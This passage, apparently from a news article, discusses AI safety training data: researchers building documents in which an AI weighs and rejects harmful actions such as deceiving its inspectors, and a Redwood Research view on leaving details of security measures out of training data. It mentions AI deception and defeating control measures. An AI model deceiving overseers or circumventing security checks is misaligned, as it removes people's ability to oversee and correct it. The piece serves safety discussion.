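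The good examples depended on warnings about AI. Tice and colleagues had a model turn essays, interviews and other writing about the dangers of AI into test scenarios, then based the documents about well-behaved AI on those scenarios. In many of the documents, an AI considers a harmful action and rejects it. Someone has to imagine how an AI might deceive its inspectors before anyone can write a convincing account of one that decides not to.

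The case for withholding some technical details from models is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that a model which has not read about security measures would have to work out for itself how to defeat them, and might make mistakes that reveal the attempt. Companies can leave such details out of the training data while researchers continue to discuss them.
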